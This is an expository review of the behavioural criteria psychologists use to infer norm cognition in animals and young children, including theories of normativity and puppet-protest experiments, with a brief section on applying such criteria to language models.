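# Criteria for norm cognition in animals and infants, and their use on AI systems

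## Norms, regularities and four behavioural signs

Norm cognition is the capacity to represent or respond to acts as required, allowed or forbidden, and not only as frequent or rare. Human adults show it most plainly in speech, as when they complain that someone jumped the queue or wore the wrong clothes to a funeral. Apes and babies don't voice such complaints, so psychologists have to infer the capacity from their behaviour. They rely mainly on four criteria: protest, punishment by a bystander, teaching, and treating a required act differently from a merely common one. Researchers have recently begun to look for similar behaviour in AI systems trained mostly on human writing.

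### What makes a pattern a norm

A social norm is a rule about what is appropriate in a community, which its members maintain by how they treat people who follow or break it. The rule may be unwritten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts the rules against theft and promise-breaking as norms, as well as rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk.

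A statistical regularity is a pattern in what individuals do, whether or not anyone expects or enforces it. People on a street take shelter when it rains, but this is no evidence of a rule about rain (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Animal Normativity*, 2026). *In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which animals in a dry landscape all gather at the only source of water. Each animal would go there even if it had never met another of its kind.

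The water hole example lacks social maintenance. A pattern is socially maintained when each individual sticks to it because of how others react. Westra and colleagues use the term "normative regularity" for a pattern of conformity that a community maintains through sanctions, rewards or both. A sanction can be an attack, avoidance or a refusal to cooperate, and a reward can be as small as company. To identify a normative regularity, they suggest watching how bystanders treat those who conform and those who don't, or checking whether an individual conforms less when nobody is there to see it.

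Copying makes it hard to tell whether a newcomer is following a norm. She may eat what the residents eat because they probably know which food is safe, which researchers call informational conformity. Or she may do it because the residents would otherwise treat her worse, which is normative conformity. Watching only her meals would not distinguish the two.

In social psychology, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) drew a related distinction in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* between descriptive norms, which are what people in a group usually do, and injunctive norms, which are what they think ought to be done. A descriptive norm alone is therefore not a social norm in the sense above. The two kinds of norm are easy to confuse because people mostly do what their neighbours approve of. Littering is an exception, since nearly everyone disapproves of it but plenty of people do it.

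Cialdini and colleagues ran an experiment in a hospital parking garage. On some occasions they littered the floor with handbills, sweet wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups, and on others they cleaned it. They tucked a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car and made sure there were no bins. Of the 139 visitors they observed, 41% of those in the littered garage threw the handbill on the ground, against 11% in the clean one. The gap was wider when an accomplice drew attention to the state of the floor by dropping a handbill in front of the visitor: 54% littered in the dirty garage and 6% in the clean one. When the accomplice only walked past, the figures were 32% and 14%. Presumably the visitors disapproved of littering equally in both conditions, so evidence of what other people do was enough to change their behaviour. *Social Norms*, a FORRT teaching text, summarises a later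 replication by Bergquist and colleagues (2021), which again found that dirty surroundings affect littering. The original 1990 experiments had suggested that a single piece of litter in a clean place makes people more careful, but the replication found that it can be enough to make them litter.

### Rules without kindness, kindness without rules

A group can have a normative regularity even if none of its members has the capacity for norm cognition. Mormon crickets, for example, march in swarms and eat swarm-mates that do not march. Westra and colleagues accept that this fits the definition of a normative regularity, even if no cricket thinks that crickets ought to march.

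Norm cognition is also different from being moral or kind. When a three-year-old boy fell into the gorilla enclosure at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois, a gorilla called Binti Jua cradled him and kept the other gorillas away until the keepers came. Sympathy would explain what she did, and it requires no thought about how gorillas are supposed to behave. Conversely, someone who shuns a neighbour for marrying outside the clan shows norm cognition but very little kindness. A norm also doesn't have to benefit anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative cognition describes a 1992 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in which punishment can stabilise any behaviour, including behaviour that harms those who practise it.

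### A village with two habits

In a hypothetical village with one well, a newcomer watches 100 visits to the well. On 90 visits, the villager arrives by the shore path (A). On the other ten, the villager comes over the hill, and nobody minds. On 60 of the 100 visits, the villager puts the lid back on the well afterwards (B). On the other 40, the villager leaves the lid off, and each time the rest of the village refuses to speak to that person for the day.

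A learner that tracks frequencies sees A done 90% of the time and B 60%. If it takes up one habit at a time, it starts with A, the shore path. A learner that tracks norms looks at what happens after an omission. None of the ten omissions of A drew a reaction, but all 40 omissions of B did, so this learner starts with B, the lid, and may never take up the path.

The two learners differ more when they meet an offender. Suppose a villager comes over the hill. The learner of frequencies gave this a probability of 0.1, so its surprise, usually measured as the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability, is 3.3 bits. Leaving the lid off has a probability of 0.4 and a surprise of only 1.3 bits. This learner therefore reacts more strongly to the act that no villager cares about, and it reacts only by correcting its estimate from 90 visits in 100 to 90 in 101. The learner of norms lets the hill-walker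 pass, but when it finds someone leaving the lid off, it objects, joins the shunning, or shows the person how the lid goes. It may lower its estimate of how many people replace the lid, but it does not conclude that replacing the lid matters less.

However, a third kind of learner, which cares only about not being shunned, also picks B. It puts the lid back when somebody is looking, and it has no reason to care about anyone else's lid unless the villagers also shun those who fail to shun offenders. In *On the Uniqueness of Human Normative Attitudes* (2019), Schmidt and Rakoczy object to treating obedience as evidence because a creature that follows a norm may simply like doing what others do, or want to stay out of trouble.

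| Learner | Takes up first | On seeing someone omit A | On seeing someone omit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of frequencies | A | More surprised; revises its estimate | Less surprised; revises its estimate |
| Of sanctions | B, at least when watched | Does nothing | Does nothing, unless inaction has a price |
| Of norms | B | Lets it pass | Objects, shuns or corrects |

### The four criteria

The learners differ in the last column of the table, which is why most of the criteria concern how an individual treats the conduct of others. None of the criteria directly shows that an individual represents an "ought". Each only makes one simpler explanation of the behaviour less likely. Westra and colleagues think that such representations are much harder to detect in behaviour than an understanding of other minds, which is already difficult to detect.

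**Protest** is an objection to another's act as wrong or mistaken, in words or by intervening. A simpler explanation for an apparent protest is personal annoyance. If a villager shouts at the lid-leaver because a leaf got into her own bucket, her shouting is not evidence that she recognises a norm. Schmidt and Rakoczy ask for signs that the objector grasps three features of a norm: that it has force, that it applies to everyone in the same position, and that people can get it wrong. In one experiment they describe, three-year-olds scolded a puppet for playing a new game incorrectly, but did not object to the identical movement when the puppet had not said it was playing. If they had merely disliked the movement, they would have objected both times. Westra and colleagues use a weaker criterion, counting as protest any behaviour that appears to show displeasure, such as a bonobo shaking its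 head. Such behaviour is far easier to record in the field, but the criterion does not rule out annoyance.

In **third-party punishment**, someone unaffected by a wrong penalises the wrongdoer. Punishment by the victim is called retaliation, and self-interest is enough to explain it, since a thief who gets hurt may steal from someone else next time. A bystander lacks this direct motive. *Chimpanzees' bystander reactions to infanticide* (2015), by Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues, starts from the observation that norms become visible when someone breaks them, because even people who aren't personally involved react negatively. But bystanders can still act out of self-interest. A high-ranking ape that steps into a fight risks little and may be displaying its power, and a human who punishes can earn a reputation for being trustworthy. Researchers also disagree about what an absence of third-party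 punishment means. Some hold that social norms can't exist without it, others that it is the only adequate behavioural evidence for them, and Westra and colleagues that it is one of several ways of maintaining them. Much of this disagreement stems from rival theories of the psychology behind norms.

**Teaching** is meant to rule out mere copying. A villager who merely copies others puts the lid back, whereas a teacher makes an effort to get somebody else to do it. Schmidt and Rakoczy report a study in which groups of three five-year-olds had to operate an apparatus together, made up their own rules for doing so, and taught these to newcomers with phrases like "One should do it like this!" The wording matters because people can also teach a technique without treating it as a norm. A mother who shows her child how to crack a nut may care only that the child can get it open. Teaching is better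 evidence of a norm when the taught method has no practical advantage, or when the teacher corrects a pupil who got the right result another way. Westra and colleagues count teaching, along with patience towards clumsy beginners, as a positive form of social maintenance, but they warn that it may need to be supported by evidence that people also respond negatively to violators.

The remaining criterion, **sensitivity to the required as opposed to the common**, is meant to rule out mere prediction. Any creature that keeps track of frequencies will be startled by a rare event, and a startled animal can look much like a disapproving one. Schmidt and Rakoczy use the philosophical distinction of direction of fit. A descriptive expectation is supposed to match the world and should change when it doesn't, whereas the world is supposed to match a normative expectation, so the pressure to change falls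 on the offender. The cleanest test compares an omission that is rare and harmless with one that is common and resented, as in the village example. Failing this test would not prove that norm cognition is absent, because people fail it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative cognition describes studies in which children and adults in the United States and China thought worse of individuals who departed from a group's habit, even though they knew only that the habit was common.

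### Language models

A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text, most of it written by humans, and then usually train further to be a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe these two stages in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic. In pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a document, such as a news article or a forum discussion, and learns to predict what comes next. In post-training, developers reward the answers and conduct they prefer and discourage the rest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use.

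A language model may show a sign of norm cognition only because its training text describes humans showing it. This report calls that possibility the text confound. For example, a model learns to produce protest by predicting what indignant people write in forum quarrels. The text confound does not arise for apes. A chimpanzee that screams at a thief may be annoyed or protecting its own interests, but it did not learn to scream from written accounts of people denouncing thieves.

 

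A model can have norms even if it inherited its tendencies from humans. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) distinguishes these inherited tendencies from definitions of a norm that require a human capacity, and objects only to the definitions. A model that inherited a bias towards agreeing with the majority can still take part in a norm, as the crickets do, even if its protests turn out to be weak evidence.

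## Theories of what thinking in terms of norms requires

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what a mind must do to treat an act as required. Some think it must consciously reflect on its own motives, which would rule out all nonhuman animals and probably toddlers. Others require little more than a group with habits and some unease when a member departs from them. A researcher's theory largely determines which of the four criteria she trusts, so two researchers can watch the same chimpanzee and draw opposite conclusions.

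### Reflection and shared purposes

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard sets the most demanding requirement. On her account, a creature thinks normatively only if it can step back from a desire and ask whether it ought to act on it. Kantians argue that a creature without this ability cannot tell what it happens to do from what it should do. Monkeys and dolphins can monitor how uncertain they are, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animal normativity, but this is far less than the awareness of obligations and reasons as such that Korsgaard requires.

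None of the four criteria would settle whether a creature has this awareness, since a bystander can punish a thief without ever wondering whether she ought to. Someone questioning her own motives out loud would be better evidence, but in practice this limits the account to humans who can talk. Critics object that the account also leaves out young children and many adults. The entry raises a further problem about moral thinking in particular. Kantians use reflection to explain why obligations have authority over us, but a creature might have a sense of obligation without being able to justify it, just as most people who think murder is wrong have no theory of why it is.

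The psychologist Michael Tomasello starts from shared intentionality, the ability to think of oneself and another person as a "we" with a joint goal. In a standard example, two people are taking a walk together. If one wanders off without a word, the other has grounds for complaint that a stranger on the same path would not have. Tomasello thinks that a sense of obligation grew out of such joint activities, and that humans later extended the "we" to whole groups. Children similarly grasp each partner's role in a shared task before they grasp what the group demands of everyone.

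Schmidt and Rakoczy hold a view of this kind, so they look for individuals who enforce norms when they have no personal stake. Children meet this criterion from about the age of three, and Tomasello and his colleagues think no other species does. However, chimpanzees, bonobos and dogs sometimes try to re-engage a partner who has broken off a joint activity, which suggests some sense of "we". It is less clear that any of them has a sense of "we" that covers its whole group, which Tomasello's account of social norms requires.

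### A built-in norm system

In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2006), Sripada and Stich propose that humans are born with a mental system specialised for norms. The system learns the norms of the surrounding community, stores them in a kind of database, and checks conduct against them. It then produces a motive to comply with the norms and to punish people who don't. The motive is intrinsic, meaning that people follow and enforce a norm for its own sake, not because they have worked out what they stand to gain. On this account, thinking in terms of norms requires neither reflection nor a "we".

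This theory supports using punishment as a criterion, especially when the punisher gives something up and has nothing to gain. The theory easily covers young children. Most of its supporters restrict it to humans because they think the system evolved with human culture, though the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick has argued that other great apes might share it. The theory also suggests a way to tell a norm follower from someone who merely fears being caught. If the motive is intrinsic, breaking a norm should take effort even when doing so is advantageous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative cognition mentions research suggesting that people may need self-control to break a promise, although the details are unclear.

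The database is the weak point, because if the stored rules are sentences in a natural language such as English, infants and animals cannot have any. The rules might instead be sentences in an inner "language of thought" that exists before speech, but cognitive scientists disagree about whether there is one.

### Norms without rules in the head

In *Naïve Normativity*, Andrews (2020) lowers the requirements further. She starts from Cristina Bicchieri's view that people follow a social norm because they believe that others follow it and that others think everyone ought to. This requires beliefs about other people's beliefs, and Andrews thinks plenty of human norms work without them. She retells a story from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich about a Mapuche man who was mixing wood ash into corn for a traditional dish. When Henrich asked him why, he said it was their custom. The man didn't know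 that the ash releases niacin, which prevents a fatal disease called pellagra, but a child who left out the ash would still be corrected.

Andrews proposes that four capacities are enough for thinking in terms of norms: recognising agents, telling members of one's own group from outsiders, learning the group's traditions from others, and responding to behaviour as appropriate or inappropriate. She finds good evidence that chimpanzees have the first three, but only preliminary evidence that they have the fourth, which is the one that makes the set normative.

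Andrews's preferred criterion is sanctioning. She argues that without speech, only sanctions can show that an individual thinks others ought to follow a rule. But she counts very mild reactions as sanctions, such as stepping back from someone who stands too close, and this makes it harder to tell disapproval from dislike. Andrews herself acknowledges that an alpha chimpanzee might break up a fight because he dislikes the noise. She replies that chimpanzees console and help each other, so we have no more reason to suspect them of pure selfishness than we have with humans. That answers the worry about selfishness, but an ape could want peace for everyone's sake without thinking that peace is required.

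Jordan Theriault and colleagues try to explain the feeling of obligation by a more general process. On their theory, the brain constantly predicts what it is about to perceive, and wrong predictions use up energy. Other people are easier to predict when we do what they expect of us. The result is a "sense of should", a felt pull towards meeting their expectations. The natural evidence for this sense is conformity to those expectations. Theriault and colleagues treat third-party punishment as a separate mechanism. The theory requires no uniquely human ability, so it could apply to many animals.

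The village with the well is a hard case for this theory. The villagers shunned everyone who left the lid off, so their reaction was predictable. A learner that only wanted to avoid surprises could leave the lid off and be shunned, as it expected. Theriault and colleagues can reply that concern for reputation is a separate motive, which they do recognise. But then the sense of should explains only part of why people put the lid back on.

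Jonathan Birch suggests that norms originated in skilled work. A toolmaker needs an internal model of how the tool should turn out, and she corrects her work when it departs from that model. In Birch's account, our ancestors first judged tools this way and later applied the same ability to each other's conduct. This suggests that correction is the main criterion for norm cognition, and that third-party punishment is one of many kinds of norm-guided behaviour. Birch thinks that only the human lineage developed such skills. Critics reply that chimpanzees choose suitable sticks when they fish for termites, which suggests they have some idea of what makes a good tool. However, a chimpanzee may reject a stick simply because it expects the stick to fail.

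### Pluralism, and Heyes's three kinds of behaviour

Westra and Andrews (2022), in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, doubt that a single capacity underlies norms. They say that every theory defines this supposed capacity, "ought-thought", in its own way, which makes evidence for one theory useless to the others. If somebody proved that chimpanzees have a mental rule against killing infants, theorists who define norm cognition by feelings would say that the rule wasn't necessary for norm cognition, and Korsgaard and Tomasello would say that it wasn't sufficient.

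Westra and Andrews would rather start with normative regularities in a community and only then ask what produces them. They expect the answer to vary from norm to norm and from person to person. At a ski resort, for example, people enforce a rule against leaving the marked runs, but most skiers stay on the runs because they lead to the lift and the car park. Some may never think about the rule. On this view, any social reaction that encourages conformity is relevant evidence, and the range of possible norm followers is very wide.

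Cecilia Heyes shares some of these doubts. She thinks that norm psychology is a "cognitive gadget", which people acquire through culture using general learning abilities. She also points out that it is unclear what it means to have a rule in one's head if the rule is unconscious. She therefore proposes that psychologists explain three kinds of behaviour: compliance, enforcement, and commentary about what people ought to do. Third-party punishment is an example of enforcement, and the five-year-olds who told newcomers "One should do it like this!" were giving commentary. Apes produce little or nothing that clearly counts as commentary, whereas language models can produce any amount of it on request.

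Westra and Andrews (2023) reply, in *Rule-ish Patterns in the Psychology of Norms*, that Heyes's account still relies on rules, because there must be something to comply with, enforce and comment on. They suggest treating a rule as a description that theorists use. On this view, saying that the villagers behave as though a rule required the lid leaves open what is in their heads. Even if Heyes defined enforcement as the rewards and punishments that keep others compliant, she would still have to say what makes an act compliant. The reply therefore seems right to methodologists who want to start from a purely behavioural definition.

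### What an "ought" does

According to conceptual role theories, a concept's role in reasoning, motivation and criticism makes it the concept it is. Someone who has the concept "and", for example, will infer "it is raining and cold" from "it is raining" and "it is cold", and will infer each of those from the combined claim. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood applied this idea to normative terms in *Conceptual Role Semantics for Moral Terms* (2001) and *The Nature of Normativity* (2007). In his account of "ought", a person who judges that she ought to do something is, roughly, committed to planning to do it. If she says that she ought to visit her aunt, but has no intention of going and sees no tension in this, she is either being irrational or using the word in some other sense.

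Wedgwood's rule concerns a person's own conduct. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described how people share rules in a group, using chess as an example. Chess players all move the queen in the same way, but they also treat this as the standard for anyone who plays. They criticise wrong moves, including their own, and accept that such criticism is justified.

Taken together, these accounts imply that an "ought" guides one's own conduct, justifies criticism, applies to everyone in the same position, and does not lapse merely because a prediction failed. The village example can illustrate a behavioural test for each of these features.

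| Part of the role | Behaviour that would fit it | What else could explain the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Guides one's own conduct | Replacing the lid when alone | Habit |
| Licenses criticism | Protesting when someone leaves the lid off | Annoyance |
| Holds for everyone | Correcting friends and strangers alike, and teaching newcomers | A general dislike of open wells |
| Stands apart from prediction | Still objecting after many people have left the lid off | Slowness to learn what is common |

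Passing all four tests would not establish the role. A villager could pass them all with a strong habit, a dislike of open wells and a poor sense of how often things happen. We would also need evidence that a single attitude causes all this behaviour. One way to get it is to change the rule. Suppose the villagers agree to leave the lid off in winter, starting tomorrow. Somebody who was following the rule should stop replacing the lid, objecting, and teaching newcomers to replace it, all at the same time. Separate habits and dislikes would fade at different rates or not at all.

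This test is easy to run on people who can talk but much harder to run on apes, because experimenters have no obvious way to tell apes that a rule has changed without also changing how others treat them. With young children, experimenters can vary whether a rule applies. The three-year-olds who scolded a puppet only when it had said it was playing the game passed a limited version of the test.

Failure is also hard to interpret, because Wedgwood's rule describes what a person is committed to, and people don't always live up to their commitments. Someone who thinks she ought to exercise but stays on the sofa still has the concept of "ought". So behaviour can be evidence for or against a creature having the concept, but no fixed list of behaviours can prove that it does. The usual criteria also mostly concern other people's conduct, whereas Wedgwood's central test is about one's own. A language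 model, for example, could learn from text to criticise wrongdoing without that criticism affecting what it does.

### Does a norm need punishing bystanders?

Some researchers hold that third-party punishment is part of what a social norm is. They can point to models in which such punishment sustains cooperation, and to economic games in which people pay to punish a selfish player who did not harm them.

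But the models show only that such punishment can maintain a norm, not that it is the only thing that can. Retaliation from the people he pushes in front of may be enough to deter someone from jumping a queue. Westra and Andrews also mention gossip, praise and the Navajo tradition of peacemaking, in which the community teaches an offender about the consequences of his act and offers him a way back. Humans may also be less willing to punish outside the laboratory than the games suggest, cultures differ in how much they punish, and there is nobody to punish when everybody obeys a norm.

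Bystanders may even refrain from punishing because of a norm. Westra and colleagues give the example of Western countries, where parents are allowed to punish a misbehaving child but strangers are not. An observer who counted only punishment by strangers would conclude that nobody cared how the child behaved.

Laura Schlingloff and Richard Moore, like Schmidt and Rakoczy, defend the more modest position that third-party punishment is the only adequate evidence of norms, even if norms can exist without it. They argue that only a bystander's reaction can distinguish a broken norm from a frustrated preference. This is a better argument, but bystanders have preferences too, like the alpha male who dislikes noise. The puppet experiment addressed this by comparing the same movement inside and outside the game. Without such a comparison, a bystander's punishment is weaker evidence than they claim.

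Westra and colleagues, along with Andrews, Birch, Fitzpatrick and Theriault, regard third-party punishment as important but not necessary. This matters when researchers look for such punishment and find none, as when captive chimpanzees did not punish a thief that stole from another ape. Researchers who make punishment part of the definition of norms can take this as evidence that chimpanzees have none. Those who see it as one of several forms of social maintenance will want to know whether the other apes avoided the thief afterwards.

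Part of the dispute comes from treating two questions as one. Schmidt and Rakoczy mainly ask whether an individual has a normative attitude, while Westra and colleagues ask whether a community has a socially maintained pattern. Retaliation and praise are good evidence of such a pattern but much weaker evidence of an individual's attitude.

### The marching crickets

Mormon crickets show how different the two questions can be. When they use up the protein and salt around them, the only source left is other crickets. Each one chases the cricket in front and flees from the one behind. Millions end up moving together, in swarms up to ten kilometres long that can cover two kilometres a day. The threat of being eaten keeps each one marching, which is why the march counts as a normative regularity.

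Critics take this as a reason to reject the definition, since they think crickets clearly have no norms. One might also object that hungry crickets go after one that stands still because it is easier to catch, not because it has broken a norm. Westra and colleagues can reply that their definition does not require any intention to enforce. If people avoid an oddly behaved neighbour only because he confuses them, their avoidance can still push him to conform.

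Westra and Andrews reject the assumption that a norm must involve a rule in somebody's head, and they suspect that this result seems absurd only to people who already make that assumption. Some human norms may also be similar to those of crickets. For example, a person who stands still on an escalator where everyone else walks will get jostled, and may learn to walk without ever thinking about what one ought to do.

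They also offer ways to narrow the category without reintroducing psychological criteria. Researchers could count only patterns that continue after the social pressure stops, as when someone waits for the green light on an empty street. Or they could count only patterns whose enforcement is also enforced, so that a villager who refused to join the shunning would be shunned too. The crickets would presumably fail both tests. The first test is also more useful for studying norm cognition, because it rules out a creature that conforms only when others are there to penalise it, though it doesn't rule out habit.

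Because this definition is so broad, finding a normative regularity in a group of apes or AI agents is no evidence that any of them thinks in terms of norms.

### Does the claim about animals predict anything?

Sánchez (2024), in *Theory-Construction in Comparative Cognition*, argues against advocates of animal normativity that a claim only about behaviour reveals very little about minds. Bees and taxi drivers, for example, can both find their way around, but by very different means. Advocates usually want to say that human and animal minds are continuous, which requires a claim about psychology.

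Sánchez thinks the psychological claim has not been properly tested. The evidence doesn't rule out self-interest, and advocates tend to infer a similar mind from similar behaviour, when that inference is what needs testing. He criticises Andrews for using separate kinds of behaviour as evidence for the capacities she proposes, such as border patrols for social learning and reactions to infanticide for punishment. These behaviours may have different evolutionary origins. He says she needs a single behaviour that shows all the capacities working together.

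His last complaint is that the claim doesn't guide research. Advocates often argue that some demanding ability, such as reading other minds, is not necessary for norms, but this doesn't tell researchers what to look for. He contrasts this with Gordon Gallup's theory of the mirror test, which predicted that animals able to recognise themselves could also introspect and attribute mental states to others. That prediction was useful because it could turn out to be false.

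Some of this criticism is unfair. Sánchez accuses advocates of ignoring negative results, yet Andrews discusses the failure of captive chimpanzees to punish and suggests that they may have feared retaliation. Westra and colleagues also propose specific experiments. In one study, low-ranking chimpanzees kept trading a token for carrot, as their alpha female did, even though most had discovered that another token would get them a grape, which they preferred. Westra and colleagues suggest letting the chimpanzees choose in private. If they then chose the grape, that would suggest that the presence of others had kept them choosing carrot.

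That hypothesis is testable, but it is about social maintenance. A chimpanzee that took the grape in private might simply have been afraid of the alpha female, so the experiment would not answer Sánchez's main objection. He finds more promise in Andrews's idea that ought-thought belongs with other ways of thinking about what is not the case, such as planning and imagining how things might have gone. If so, animals that do well on tests of planning should also do well on tests of norm cognition. But researchers don't yet have an agreed test of norm cognition to compare with the planning tests.

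## Protest and correction in experiments with young children

Psychologists' nearest thing to an agreed test of norm cognition is one they use with two- and three-year-olds. An adult shows the child how to do something, a puppet then does it differently, and the researchers record whether the child objects. Children this young can't say much about rules in an interview, but many of them will scold the puppet. Watching whether they follow the rule themselves would tell researchers less, since the children might only want to stay out of trouble. *The emergence of human prosociality*, a 2014 review, argues that someone who enforces a norm with nothing to gain or lose seems to care about how the group does things.

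### The daxing game

The method goes back to *The Sources of Normativity* (2008), by Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello. Their first experiment had 24 three-year-olds (35 to 38 months old) and 24 two-year-olds (25 to 28 months), all German speakers from city daycare centres. It began with three warm-up tasks in which a hand puppet called Max made a practical mistake. These tasks got the children used to Max making mistakes and showed them that they could step in.

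Max then left, and an experimenter brought out a polystyrene board with a gutter at one end, a toy block, and two pieces of wood that fitted together to make a bat. She showed the child two ways to get the block into the gutter: pushing it with the bat, and tilting the board so that it slid down. In the experimental condition, she called the pushing "daxing", a made-up word, and treated the tilting as an accidental mistake. In the control condition, she presented both neutrally, as things one could do with the board. After the child had a turn, Max came back and announced that he was going to either dax or show the child something. Either way, he tilted the board twice, for about 15 seconds each time. Every child did two tasks in each condition.

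Observers coded the children's reactions from video. They counted an objection as normative protest if it contained normative vocabulary, as in "No! It does not go like this!" They counted orders such as "Take the stick!" as imperative protest, which is more ambiguous because a child may give orders just to get what she wants. They gave each task the highest code the child reached in it.

Three-year-olds produced significantly more normative protest when tilting was a mistake than when it wasn't. Rakoczy and colleagues show the exact rates only in a chart, but *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) puts the three-year-olds' average at between 0.8 and 1 out of the two experimental tasks, a little under half. The three-year-olds rarely objected in the control condition. Two-year-olds showed no reliable difference in normative protest between the conditions. When the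 researchers counted orders as protest too, protest was more common in the experimental condition, and the effect did not differ reliably between the ages.

Max made the same movement in both conditions, so a dislike of tilting can't explain the difference. A single order such as "Take the stick!" might express a preference, but if children say such things mainly when tilting is a mistake, they are probably responding to the mistake.

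However, the children in the control condition never learned a rule, so the two conditions differed in more than whether Max broke one. In a second experiment, another 24 three-year-olds therefore learned games with rules in both conditions, after first building things with blocks in the ordinary way. In one game, a half-red, half-blue block served as a die, and a player could put a block through the matching hole in a wall only when blue came up. Max then came in, said either that he would dax too or that he would rather build, and built with the blocks in both cases. The three-year-olds protested far more when he had said he would dax, whether or not the researchers counted orders as protest. A group of 24 two-year-olds, who played a one-step version, showed the same difference but used too few normative words for a separate analysis.

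So after the same lesson, children protested against the same act mainly when Max had said he was playing. Their expectations about what people usually do with blocks can't explain this difference, because those expectations would have been the same in both conditions. But children may also expect people to do what they have just said they will do, and only one of Max's announcements turned out to be false.

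### Pretence, place and group

In a follow-up, *Taking Fiction Seriously* (2008), Rakoczy left out the explicit rule. An experimenter and a child pretended that one clothes peg was a knife and that the others were carrots, which they peeled, fried and ate. Max joined in, said he would eat something too, and "ate" either a carrot or the knife. Three-year-olds protested in 50% of the trials when he ate the knife and in 8% when he ate a carrot, compared with 21% and zero for two-year-olds. The few protests when he ate a carrot were about something else, as when a child told him that he had to cook it first. These rates include mild corrections such as "This is a knife. That is a carrot!" The control is looser than in the daxing game because Max picked up a different peg, but nobody had taught the children how the game ought to go.

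In *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009), familiar objects had their ordinary use at one location and a special role in a game at another. When somebody used them in the ordinary way at the game location, three-year-olds objected, with remarks like "You are not allowed to clean here", but they did not object to the same act at the other location. Two-year-olds did not make this distinction. Because the location showed whether the rule applied, the three-year-olds could not have relied on language alone to tell whether it did.

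The most informative follow-up examined who children think has to obey a norm. In *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) tested 64 three-year-olds. The child, the experimenter and the puppet Max wore matching bracelets and called themselves Daxos. A second puppet, Henri, wore a black bracelet, had a French accent and introduced himself as a Fendi from far away. In some tasks, the experimenter said "We do it like this!" and performed an action with some objects, and then one of the puppets did something else with them. In other tasks, the puppet destroyed something the experimenter had made, for example by bursting a balloon on which she had drawn a flower.

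| Offence | Average number of tasks with protest, out of four: Max | Henri |
|---|---|---|
| Playing the game differently | 1.81 | 0.56 |
| Destroying somebody's work | 1.81 | 1.75 |

The children held only Max to the game rule, but they held both puppets to the rule against destroying things. Dislike of Max doesn't explain the difference, because 14 of the 16 children who saw him break the game rules chose him over Henri to play with a toy dolphin. Shyness about correcting Henri doesn't explain it either, because the children corrected both puppets equally often on practical tasks, such as getting a music box to play. In a follow-up with 32 more children, Henri's replacement had no accent and the experimenter said only "Look what I have here!" before she acted. The children still protested more against Max, with an average of 2.06 for him and 0.75 for the outsider.

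Schmidt and Rakoczy require evidence that a child takes a norm to apply to everyone in the same position, and this experiment comes close to providing it. The children seem to have treated group membership as part of the position. They might instead have excused the outsider for not knowing the rule. Schmidt and colleagues reply that both puppets had watched the demonstration, and that in earlier experiments children corrected even puppets that did not know the rule.

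### Correction and teaching

Many children not only objected but also told Max what to do or offered to show him. These corrections are evidence in their own right, because a child has to know what Max should have done to correct him, whereas an annoyed child can say "no" without an alternative in mind. Children can also teach in order to pass on a useful technique, but this is unlikely in the original daxing game, where tilting the board gets the block into the gutter as well as pushing it does.

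Three-year-olds also correct unjustified criticism. In Schmidt et al. (2013), a puppet objected without justification to someone playing a game in the accepted way. Children took the player's side, with remarks like "Yes, you may play with it", so they don't assume that whoever protests is right.

The wording of children's corrections is the best evidence that they are not just stating their own wishes. "I don't want you to do that" expresses a preference, while "it doesn't go like that" applies to anyone who plays the game. Tomasello (2023), in *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions*, takes such impersonal language as a clear sign that children are expressing more than a personal desire.

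Köymen, Lieven and colleagues (2014), in *Children's Norm Enforcement in Their Interactions With Peers*, studied this wording in disputes between real children. They taught pairs of friends a sorting game separately. In some pairs one child learned to sort by colour and the other by shape, and neither knew that the other had learned a different rule. The researchers then left them to play together. They coded a protest as normative if it met any one of four conditions:

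- It stated a general rule with the German verb for "come", "go" or "belong", as in "Green comes with green".
- It contained a verb like "must", "ought to" or "allowed to".
- It contained a word like "wrong" or "correct".
- It was a set phrase such as "It doesn't go like that" or "We do it like that".

Three-year-olds phrased 80% of their normative protests impersonally, with a thing as the subject and a verb of movement or belonging, as in "the red marble goes in here". Only 9% had a person as the subject, as in "You have to put the blue ones in". Five-year-olds in the same study used the impersonal form in 66% of their normative protests. In a second study, five-year-olds used it in 61% and seven-year-olds in 57%.

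The high percentages partly reflect the coding, because the verbs that made a sentence count as normative largely overlap with those that defined the impersonal form. As a result, no impersonal sentence was coded as a non-normative protest. The children may also have been echoing the experimenter, who had taught them the game with sentences like "All the green ones go here". But echoing is probably not the whole explanation, because when she said in the second study that the pieces "must go" in a certain row, the children did not use "must" more often.

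Three-year-olds also had normative disputes more often than five-year-olds in pairs that had learned both rules, where a partner who sorted by shape was not necessarily doing anything wrong. They seem to have seen the rule as a fact about the game, and not yet as something players could settle between themselves.

### Disobedience, inability or mismatch

Brandl and colleagues accept that children notice something wrong when Max tilts the board, but they offer three explanations for the protest that don't involve a norm of the game.

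Children may object because Max is disobeying an adult. The experimenter introduced the game, and the child may be acting on her behalf. When Brandl and colleagues repeated the daxing task, many children looked at the experimenter first and stepped in only after she ignored them.

Or children may think that Max can't do any better, and want to help. The warm-up tasks could have given them this idea, since Max had just failed at several simple things. Tunçgenç and colleagues (2013) tested Turkish two- and three-year-olds with a puppet that tried to play correctly but couldn't, for instance because its hands were tied. Children offered more help than when the puppet was unwilling to play correctly, but just as much of what researchers code as normative protest. A sentence like "You're doing it wrong" can evidently be part of an attempt to help.

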